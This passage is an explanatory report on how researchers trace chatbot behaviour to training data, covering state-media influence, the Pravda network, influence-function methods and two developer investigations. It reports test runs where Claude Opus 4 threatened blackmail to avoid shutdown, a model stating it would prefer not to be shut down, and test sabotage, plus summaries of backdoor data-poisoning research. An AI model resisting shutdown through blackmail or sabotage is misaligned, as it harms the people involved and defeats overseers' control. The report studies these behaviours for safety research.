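Researchers can compare Chinese answers by script, because mainland China uses Simplified characters while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counted how many of 1,200 answers in each script or language contained Chinese propaganda. For OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the share was 4.83% in Simplified Chinese, 1.58% in Traditional Chinese and 0.17% in English. This suggests that text from the mainland matters more than the Chinese language itself. The comparison doesn't separate scripted news from other mainland writing, so the third study's ranking of the three kinds of text remains the best evidence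 that state media has its own effect.

Censorship could also influence a model by removing text. If newspapers can't print criticism of the president, a model trained on the country's web has less criticism to learn from. The researchers count this as part of state media control, but no corpus search can trace it, because the censored text isn't in the corpus.

### The post-training explanation

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) argue that bias about countries comes from post-training. They tested seven open-weight models before and after post-training by describing invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asking which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favored China by odds of about 18 to 1, and the three Western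 models had moved against China.

Bladon and Bent's results on prompt language challenge Waight and colleagues less than their paper's title suggests. Five of the seven finished chatbots became more pro-China when prompted in Chinese, but on average this shift wasn't reliably larger than in the same models before post-training. All seven earlier versions also leaned more toward China when prompted in Chinese, though most only slightly. Post-training can't have caused those earlier shifts, unless a developer had mixed post-training examples into the earlier version, which Bladon and Bent suspect for one model. Another model rarely gave a usable answer before post-training.

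The two teams also measured different things. Bladon and Bent left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which China's official positions are strongest, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both teams could be right if pretraining produces some difference between languages and post-training sets each model's overall lean.

Waight and colleagues respond to such doubts by saying that none of their studies could prove the claim alone, but that together they make a compelling argument. The corpus search shows that the material was available, the phrase test makes it likely that commercial models trained on official wording, and the Llama experiment shows that training on this material can shift answers in the direction the audits found. Together, the six studies make influence on commercial chatbots likely, but they don't measure how large it is, because none compares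 a commercial model with a version trained without state media.

### Propaganda sites in Common Crawl

In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, used two of the same methods to study influence campaigns. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for the campaigns' pages, then tried to extract those pages from Llama 3.1 405B. They gave the version from before chatbot training an article's opening sentence and checked whether it continued with the rest.

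| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| English pages of the Pravda network | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Not tested, because most are newer than the model's training data |
| An article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine from RT, a Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing |
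| Articles on the sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Empty shells in the pages checked | Nothing |

The RT result is good evidence that Llama memorized the article, and therefore that its training data contained the text, though the copy could have come from another site that reprinted it. DFRLab doesn't report how many RT articles it tried, so the result is weak evidence of how much of RT's output the model memorized. DFRLab also didn't test whether the article changed the model's answers about Ukraine.

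DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that pages in Common Crawl aren't necessarily in a model's training data. That is true, but the result is weak evidence for it, because models reproduce very little of what they train on. Repetition may explain why the Doppelgänger and RT results differ. Common Crawl had captured the RT article at least 17 times, while most of the 10,000 Doppelgänger pages may have appeared only once or twice.

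Investigators should open archived pages as well as count them, because an archived page may not contain its article. The Glassbridge sites, for example, load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, so it archived the addresses and layouts of these pages but not the articles. Press releases on the same sites load without JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one of them almost verbatim. That release, about an Iraq War documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, also ran on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may have learned it there instead.

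#### The 250-document comparison

DFRLab warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of very large models, but the study it cites tested something much narrower. Anthropic published that study in October 2025 with Britain's Alan Turing Institute and AI Security Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents, in which a rare trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger, but behaved normally otherwise.

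The study didn't test whether 250 pages could make a model repeat a false claim in answer to an ordinary question. Its trigger appeared only in the planted documents, so no other training data could weaken their effect, whereas other pages about Ukraine could weaken the effect of a false story on the subject. The study's largest model was also small by current standards, with about a thirtieth as many weights as the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

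DFRLab also says that the only way to fix a poisoned model is to retrain it fully, which is very expensive. The 2025 study doesn't support this either, since further training on clean examples weakened the effect.

### Whether Pravda stories arrive through training or search

Researchers agree that chatbots have repeated stories from the Pravda network, but disagree on how the chatbots pick them up. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which introduces an open multilingual model, summarizes the case that the stories come from training data. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than to reach human readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of responses. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data. *“Pravda” Network*, by the Finnish research company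 CheckFirst, reports that the campaign is succeeding in "polluting" language models.

Much of the evidence concerns search rather than training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with CheckFirst, found chatbots citing Pravda sites, which points to retrieval if search software attached the links. By 2026, DFRLab was describing the earlier investigations, including its own, as evidence about retrieval and treating training as a separate question.

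The dates also make retrieval more likely than training in the early cases. DFRLab found only 37 Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024, and the models behind the ten audited chatbots had finished pretraining months before the audit came out in early 2025. They could have learned very little from Pravda pages in Common Crawl, though developers' own crawlers may have collected more. DFRLab's later count of 40,000 covers only English, while Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* lists 306 domains associated with the network. A chatbot could also have learned a story from another outlet that Pravda had copied. The Pravda page would then support the answer without having influenced it.

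For newer models, training is a more realistic route, but 40,000 pages are still very few compared with the roughly two billion in one monthly Common Crawl release. Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, roughly 200 times as many, although that count includes repeated captures of the same page. DFRLab writes that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers, but its audit didn't test this. The risk is greatest for subjects that few other sites cover, because the model has little else to learn from.

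Influence through retrieval is easier to demonstrate, because a researcher can change the retrieved pages without changing the model. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media, the models' answers about territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims. Articles in English, written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

To test whether a model learned false claims in training, an investigator could choose details that appeared only on Pravda sites, starting in 2025. The investigator could then turn search off and compare models with knowledge cutoffs before and after the details appeared. If only the newer models repeat the details, they probably learned them in training.

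## What influence calculations with full access show

Researchers who have both a model's weights and its training data can estimate which documents changed an answer without looking for natural experiments. They have done this for models with up to 52 billion weights. Their results are the best reference outsiders have for checking methods such as corpus search. But the estimates depend on approximations, and several studies from 2026 found that these estimates can miss the documents that mattered.

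### Leaving one document out

The ideal test of a document's influence is to train the same model with and without it, a method researchers call leave-one-out retraining. Doing this for every document in C4 would take 365 million extra training runs.

An influence function estimates the result from the one model that exists. Statisticians devised it in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adopted it in 2017. For a corpus of N documents, the estimated change in a quantity f after removing document x is:

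change in f ≈ (1/N) × gradient of f × H⁻¹ × gradient of the loss on x

For a chatbot, f is usually the log-probability of its answer. Researchers call the answer the query. A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast a quantity rises as that weight increases. The gradient of the loss on x shows how training on x moved the weights, and the gradient of f shows which movements make the answer more probable. H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any movement that would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

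The smallest case is a model with a single weight, θ, that has to fit the numbers 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², the best fit is the mean, 5. Removing 9 leaves a mean of 3, so the true shift is −2. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts:

shift in θ ≈ (1/3) × (1/1) × (5 − 9) = −1.33

The prediction is too small because the formula uses the curvature for all three numbers. Removing 9 lowers the curvature from 1 to 2/3, and dividing −1.33 by 2/3 gives the true shift of −2. For N numbers, the true shift is (mean − z)/(N − 1) and the predicted one is (mean − z)/N, so the prediction falls short by a third with three numbers but by only 0.1% with 1,000.

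Applying the formula to a query adds another approximation. Suppose f is the loss on a new number, 6. Its gradient at θ = 5 is −1, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will raise this loss by 1.33. The loss actually rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5, because its slope gets steeper as θ moves away from 6. This error also shrinks when removing one document barely changes the weights, as in a large corpus.

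The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss and that only one setting of the weights achieves it. Large models break both assumptions, and more data doesn't fix this. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many settings fit the data about equally well. In some directions the curvature is zero or negative, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse.

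Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, handled this by using a version of the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues and adding a small constant to its diagonal. The resulting score estimates how the model would change if the document counted for more or less while a penalty kept the weights and predictions close to their present values. This leaves out some of what happens in a full training run, where an early document can affect what the model learns from later ones.

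### EK-FAC and TrackStar

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Nobody can store that table, let alone invert it. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which works roughly like this:

1. Ignore any interaction between different layers of the model, so that each layer has its own smaller table.
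2. Replace each layer's table with the product of two far smaller ones, one describing the signals that enter the layer and the other describing the gradients at its output.
3. Measure how large the gradients really are along the main directions of that product, and correct the scale to match.
4. Multiply the query's gradient by the inverse of the result, then compare it with the gradient of each candidate passage.

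For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the exact table would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, while the two small tables have about 285 million in total. The researchers also left out the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words, and scored only the other main type of layer, which holds most of the weights.

Estimating the curvature takes a lot of computing, but researchers only have to do it once per model. Step 4 is the bottleneck, because it needs a gradient for every passage. Scoring an entire pretraining corpus this way takes about as much computing as pretraining the model, and must be repeated for each new query. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computing needed by compressing the gradients of many queries and comparing them all with each passage in a single pass. They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, which was only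 a fraction of the corpus.

TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues used on C4, makes the gradients small enough to keep:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each passage, and divide each number in it by that number's typical size.
2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. Reduce the directions that many passages or queries share, such as those that only reflect the wording of the question template.
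4. Scale every gradient to the same length, so that a long passage doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large.
5. Do the same for the query, and rank the passages by how closely their gradients match it.

The scaling in step 4 matters a lot. Without both it and step 3, the method almost never found a passage stating the fact in question. TrackStar computes each passage's gradient only once, so a new query takes little computation, but the stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

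In a third project, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC on two models from the AI company Cohere. The three projects scored very different amounts of training text.

| | Method | Largest model | Training text scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | EK-FAC | 52 billion weights | At least 10 million passages, about 5 billion tokens |
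| Ruis and colleagues | EK-FAC | 35 billion weights | 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens |
| Chang and colleagues | TrackStar | 8 billion weights | All 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens |

If Cohere's corpus had a trillion tokens, Ruis and colleagues would have scored 0.25% of it, and the passage that most influenced an answer could easily be in the part they didn't score.

### What influential documents look like

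Grosse and colleagues found that influential passages share less wording with the output as models grow. In one example, an AI assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's lonely computer pleads with its crew, and the next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

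If these scores are right, searching a corpus for the words of such a reply would miss much of what shaped it in a large model. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a keyword search to select 10,000 candidate passages before scoring them, and they warn that this search misses passages related to the query only by theme.

Influence was also spread thinly across many passages. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means it would raise the probability by about 10%. Among the eight queries with plotted scores, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1. Looking for a single source page for this kind of output is probably a mistake.

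Word order also mattered. Passages had a noticeable influence only when the words related to the prompt came before those related to the completion. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", that favors passages that mention the office before the name, but a keyword search doesn't distinguish these from passages that mention the name first.

The influence scores describe smaller models that had only been pretrained, while the assistant's replies came from a larger, post-trained model. The scores can therefore suggest how a model became able to produce a reply, but not why the finished assistant gave that reply instead of another.

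#### Facts and reasoning

Ruis and colleagues compared 40 factual questions with 40 simple mathematical ones for each model. They ranked the 5 million passages by influence on each answer, then checked whether any of the top 500 contained the answer.

| | Model with 7 billion weights | Model with 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

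The models may also have learned the answers to the remaining factual questions from pages that state them, since part of the corpus wasn't scored. The larger model was also asked more obscure questions, such as the year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, so the drop from 55% to 30% isn't good evidence that larger models depend less on pages stating a fact. Some of the influential pages gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, so an outsider searching only for English phrases would miss them.

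Missing pages are a less convincing explanation for the reasoning results. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found steps of the answers in the 5 million passages, but those passages weren't in the top 500. The influential passages often showed how to solve that type of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included a JavaScript function that calculates a slope and a multiple-choice question about the formula. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers.

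Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures rather than looking up answers. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare passages missing from the sample, but consider this unlikely for sums this simple. For an outsider, a page that shares a worked answer with a chatbot's output is therefore weaker evidence of influence than a page that shares an obscure fact.

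### Keyword search and influence scores

The usual rival to influence scores is BM25, the formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents. It adds up a weight for each query word that a document contains. In a corpus of C documents, the weight of a word that occurs in n of them is:

weight = log[(C − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1]

In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 6.9. A word that occurs in 950,000 has a weight of about 0.05, so a match on a rare word like "willow" counts for far more than a match on "the". The standard version of BM25 also raises the score somewhat when a word is repeated and adjusts for long documents. It uses nothing from the model, so outsiders can run it on any collection they can download.

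Chang and colleagues compared BM25, a keyword search, with TrackStar, an influence method. They scored each search by the position of the first passage that stated the fact: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately. On average, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% and BM25's by 0.83%.

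Finding the wrong pages doesn't fully explain BM25's lower score. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the researchers trained the model on sentences known to state the fact. These raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. A passage can help by making a type of answer more likely. For a question about which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Other top passages look like errors, including a podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

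As models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, so the two methods disagreed less. Today's commercial models are far larger than the 8-billion-weight model in this experiment, so a page that states a fact may be a better guide to what influenced them. Nobody has checked this on such a model, and the trend may not continue.

An extra training step on a passage shows only what the passage adds to a model that has finished training, not how the model would differ if it had been trained without the passage.

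#### Results that point the other way

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts and got the opposite result. They let the model write whole sentences, then trained it for one step on the passages each method had picked. Training on BM25's top ten passages changed the probability of the sentence by 57.0% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's top ten and 8.8% for random passages.

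Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Berdoz and colleagues counted any change, including a fall in probability, and left out the part of TrackStar that adjusts for the type of query. Their model was also tiny, and Grosse and colleagues had found that shared wording matters more in small models. Shared wording seemed to matter less for style. When Berdoz and colleagues used a model trained on old books, a search that compares passages by meaning beat BM25 by a wide margin.

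*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the wider evidence as conflicting, with BM25 ahead of gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and behind on others. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) make the most direct comparison in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They ran 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights and measured how far the methods' rankings agreed. Scores from BM25 and other keyword methods were little help in predicting which of two documents a gradient method would rank higher, with predictions right at most about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

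This result shows that keyword search is a poor substitute for an influence calculation, but not which method was correct. Even among the gradient methods, the full rankings computed with the Hessian had almost no correlation with those computed without it.

### How reliable the scores are

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and models that hadn't finished learning their fine-tuning data. They also made the more basic objection that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior.

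In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence scores against a known answer. They chose a grammatical pattern or a set of facts, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences containing it. If only the first model passed a test item, it had probably learned the item from the removed sentences. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed.

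For each item they had a correct version and a wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version. These are the results for their largest model and, in the last row, for one trained on Wikipedia:

| What the researchers removed | Share of the top ten that contained it, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
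| Sentences like "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Questions like "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives like "himself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in openly licensed text | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

The scores clearly detected something, since the removed sentences were a small part of the corpus. Many of the other top sentences were also related to the test item. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model choose "himself". But for facts, which matter most to someone tracing a claim, roughly two-thirds or more of the top sentences didn't mention both halves of the fact. With K-FAC, a simpler method related to EK-FAC, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half, such as Paris but not France.

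Some of those matches look like a side effect of the method. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these matches to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, because a single name makes up most of a very short sentence.

BM25 scored low on facts partly because of how the test was designed. The correct and wrong versions differed only in the answer, so subtracting one score from the other left BM25 searching for a single word. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone. That is closer to an outsider's position, because a real chatbot reply usually comes without a matching wrong version to subtract.

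#### Facts that survived the removal

The experiment also shows how hard it is to remove a fact from a corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many sentences that mentioned only one. By their figures, the model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough coverage to learn right. The model trained on the filtered text failed on 261 of those, so it still got about 60% right.

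The filter probably missed some sentences that used an unusual form of a name. The test also listed possible answers, so a model could sometimes pick the right one from general patterns. Still, deleting nearly every page that states a fact often left the model's answer unchanged, so it is risky to assume that a page influenced an answer just because the page states that answer.

The models in this study were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the researchers trained each only once. The method also takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU hours to check its scores by retraining. Nobody has done anything comparable for a commercial chatbot.

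#### Following the training run

Some newer methods follow a training run step by step instead of working only from the finished model, which avoids the assumption that training reached the lowest possible loss. But in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found another source of error, which is that the methods assumed a simple rule for updating the weights. Developers usually train with AdamW, which also takes earlier gradients into account.

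Deng and colleagues compared each example's estimated influence with the measured effect of rerunning the training with that example left out of one step. A correlation of 1 would mean the estimates ranked the examples perfectly. For a Llama model with a billion weights, accounting for the AdamW optimizer raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried, which changes the weights least per step. At the highest learning rate, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. Errors in the estimates also built up over the training steps after the example. Pretraining runs are very long, so documents that a model saw early may be especially hard to score.

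Chance also affects influence scores. *Small edits, large models* (2026) scored 72 documents using MAGIC, a method that works backward through the whole training run. The order in which the model sees documents affects the scores, and earlier work had suggested that a single run can contain noise that the method's own checks don't reveal, so the researchers repeated the calculation with five random orders. By contrast, the large pretraining studies by Grosse, Ruis, Chang and their colleagues analyzed models that had each been trained only once.

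#### Deleting the influential examples

If a score measures influence, removing the highest-scoring examples should change the model's behavior. The results so far are mixed. Ruis and colleagues removed influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight model, and its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random ones. Berdoz and colleagues retrained a small model without the passages their own method had picked, and the model assigned lower probabilities to its earlier sentences, but they tested only four sentences.

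Two other studies found much weaker effects. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the data and retrained four open models after deleting those examples or doubling their weight. The effects were small and inconsistent, and some were opposite to the prediction. But rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behavior strongly, and much more than rewriting those in randomly chosen examples.

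The scores in that experiment identified examples where changing the content would matter, but they didn't show that the model needed the originals. Other examples probably taught the same thing, just as thousands of pages give the Moon's diameter. The deletion results are more relevant to tracing an answer to its source.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a 2025 study of toxic language. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut a small model's toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring individual words worked far better, because a few odd words could give a harmless page a high score.

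### What the results support

In these studies, corpus search worked well for finding documents that support an answer. BM25 did this far better than TrackStar on a full pretraining corpus. A stand-in corpus also works for this.

A passage found by search is only a candidate for having influenced an output. The evidence against assuming more is strong for reasoning and themes, but somewhat weaker for obscure facts, where influential passages stated the answer fairly often. Comparing models is a better way to study influence because it can test what happens when a large body of text is missing from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues' pairs of models are a controlled version of the natural experiments that outsiders look for. Their results also suggest that outsiders have a better chance of showing the influence of thousands of articles than of one page.

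An influence score estimates how training on a text would change a model's answer, whether or not the text was in the training data. Anyone with open weights can compute a gradient for a document written yesterday, and it may score highly. A high score for an author's novel is therefore not evidence that the developer trained on it. Influence scores don't establish memorization either. Extracting the text from the model tests that directly, and retraining without the passage is a better check on where the memorized words came from.

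Nobody seems to have traced a set of chatbot replies through a stand-in corpus, as an outsider would, and compared the results with influence calculations on the model's real training data. Fully open models such as OLMo would make this possible. Schoenegger and Roth's study comes closest, but every method in it used the same fine-tuning data. There is no such comparison for membership tests or for differences between languages. The large pretraining studies did not cover post-training, so they can't trace a habit that a chatbot picked up there.

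## Two developers' investigations of odd chatbot behaviour

Developers can trace habits that come from post-training because they have records outsiders lack, such as conversation logs, reward scores, example data and copies of the model saved during training. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published such an investigation. OpenAI traced its models' frequent use of the word "goblin" to a training reward. Anthropic suggested that its Claude 4 models had attempted blackmail in tests because they had picked up the behavior from science fiction.

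### OpenAI's goblins

In late April 2026, people noticed an odd line in the instructions OpenAI gives its models in Codex, its coding tool. The line, which Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) quotes, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, guessed in an April 28 post that without the line the model would mention goblins a lot; the post is included in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The next day, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirmed and explained the habit.

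The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include creature words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in "goblin" mentions, OpenAI found in its logs that most came from replies using Nerdy, a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so its replies averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the average for other replies.

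That gap alone doesn't show that training was the cause, since an instruction to be playful could lead a model to mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. OpenAI therefore examined its reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model writes many answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

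Comparing answers to the same task is a good control because it rules out higher scores for fantasy-themed tasks as the explanation. But the 76.2% figure measures how often creature words went with a higher score, not how much higher it was. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness could have earned the higher scores. Either way, training on these scores would have made goblins more common.

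The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that mentions of creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI never offered with the Nerdy personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4.

Model-written examples probably strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples in later training, so a word that the reward made common can become even more common. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's example data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

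OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so Codex needed the extra instruction. OpenAI didn't report a comparison between two models that differed only in whether they trained with the reward. Several independent records are still strong evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, but they don't show how much of it the reward caused.

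Outsiders could have repeated only some of these steps:

| Finding | What an outsider could do by prompting | What required inside access |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 | Send the same prompts to successive versions and count the word | Conversation logs, to measure everyday use |
| Nerdy produced 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of replies | Compare replies with Nerdy on and off, until March 2026 | Conversation logs, to calculate the shares |
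| The reward favored creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Nothing | Training answers and their reward scores |
| Mentions rose with and without the Nerdy instructions | Check whether finished models use the words without Nerdy | Samples from during training |
| Example data contained creature words | Nothing | The example data |

#### What outsiders guessed

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written shortly before OpenAI's explanation, shows how much outsiders had worked out. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, had used its own traffic to plot how often successive GPT models used creature words, and confirmed the habit. The writer Scott Alexander guessed that a few of the people who rate answers for OpenAI had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference. This was close to OpenAI's explanation, though OpenAI blames a reward for one personality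 and doesn't mention the tastes of individual raters.

The post's own experiments gave misleading results. Five GPT versions each answered several questions ten times. When asked for a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked what they would discuss about fantasy and adventure, the versions mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 replies. The post concluded that the results counted against the reward explanation and slightly favored a link with coding. A follow-up after OpenAI's announcement conceded that Alexander seemed to have been right.

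The questions were a poor test of the habit. OpenAI had found goblins in playful metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. Ten replies are also too few to detect a rare habit, since a word that appears in one reply in 100 would be absent from all ten about 90% of the time. One commenter, whose settings asked for a wry sense of humor, told the model that goblins were welcome and then reported them in every other turn of the conversation. A better experiment would send hundreds of casual prompts to each version, with and without instructions to be playful.

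#### The blog post that came too late

An online commenter suggested another source for the word "goblin", a widely read blog post titled *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (Willison, 2025). Willison published it in September 2025, two months before GPT-5.1, and nicknamed the model his "Research Goblin" because it kept digging for information. The timing seemed to fit, and so did the post's nerdy tone.

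Earlier conversations ruled out Willison's post as the origin of the habit. Ace Linguist searched a personal ChatGPT history and found "gremlin" on November 23, 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on March 27, 2025. Other users had noticed goblins by April 2025, and the commenter withdrew the suggestion. The post could have reinforced the habit later, but there is no evidence that it did.

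Ace Linguist suspected that the source was social media text, because people on Tumblr and Reddit often call themselves goblins or gremlins. OpenAI made a deal in 2024 to train on Reddit content, and reportedly made one with Tumblr's owner. Mentions of the creatures became frequent in the blogger's chats about a month after GPT-4.5 came out. The blogger presents the idea as a guess because there was no public information on whether that model had trained on the new data.

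This guess is compatible with OpenAI's explanation. A reward can only favor words that the model already produces, so the model must have learned to mention goblins in some earlier training. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities. That is a good argument that the internet doesn't fully explain the surge, but the phrase could still have come from there. OpenAI also acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

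Researchers have investigated few verbal habits in such detail. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) review research on the overuse of words such as "delve". They report that training on people's preferences between answers is a plausible source, but that the exact mechanism is unsettled. They also found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

### Why Claude 4 models attempted blackmail

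Anthropic investigated a more serious behavior, blackmail, but its explanation was less specific. In its best-known test, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in up to 96% of runs. The people and companies in these tests were fictional, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports no evidence of such behavior in real use. Models from other developers also attempted blackmail, which suggests a shared cause. This could be pretraining text or similarities in their post-training methods.

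Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses:

1. Anthropic's training in good behavior had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. The behavior had carried over from other post-training, such as training meant to improve the model's abilities.
3. Safety training hadn't covered situations like these, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

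They concluded that Claude 4 behaved this way largely because it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests gave it tools and let it act on its own.

#### Evidence for the fall-back

Claude Sonnet 4, in a test where it could sabotage cancer research, misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had linked good behavior to the Claude character, and that the model relied more on expectations from before that training when playing someone else. The name explains only part of the problem, because Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

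Another experiment changed the expectations. The researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. They then trained it on general chats and compared it with a model that hadn't been trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios.

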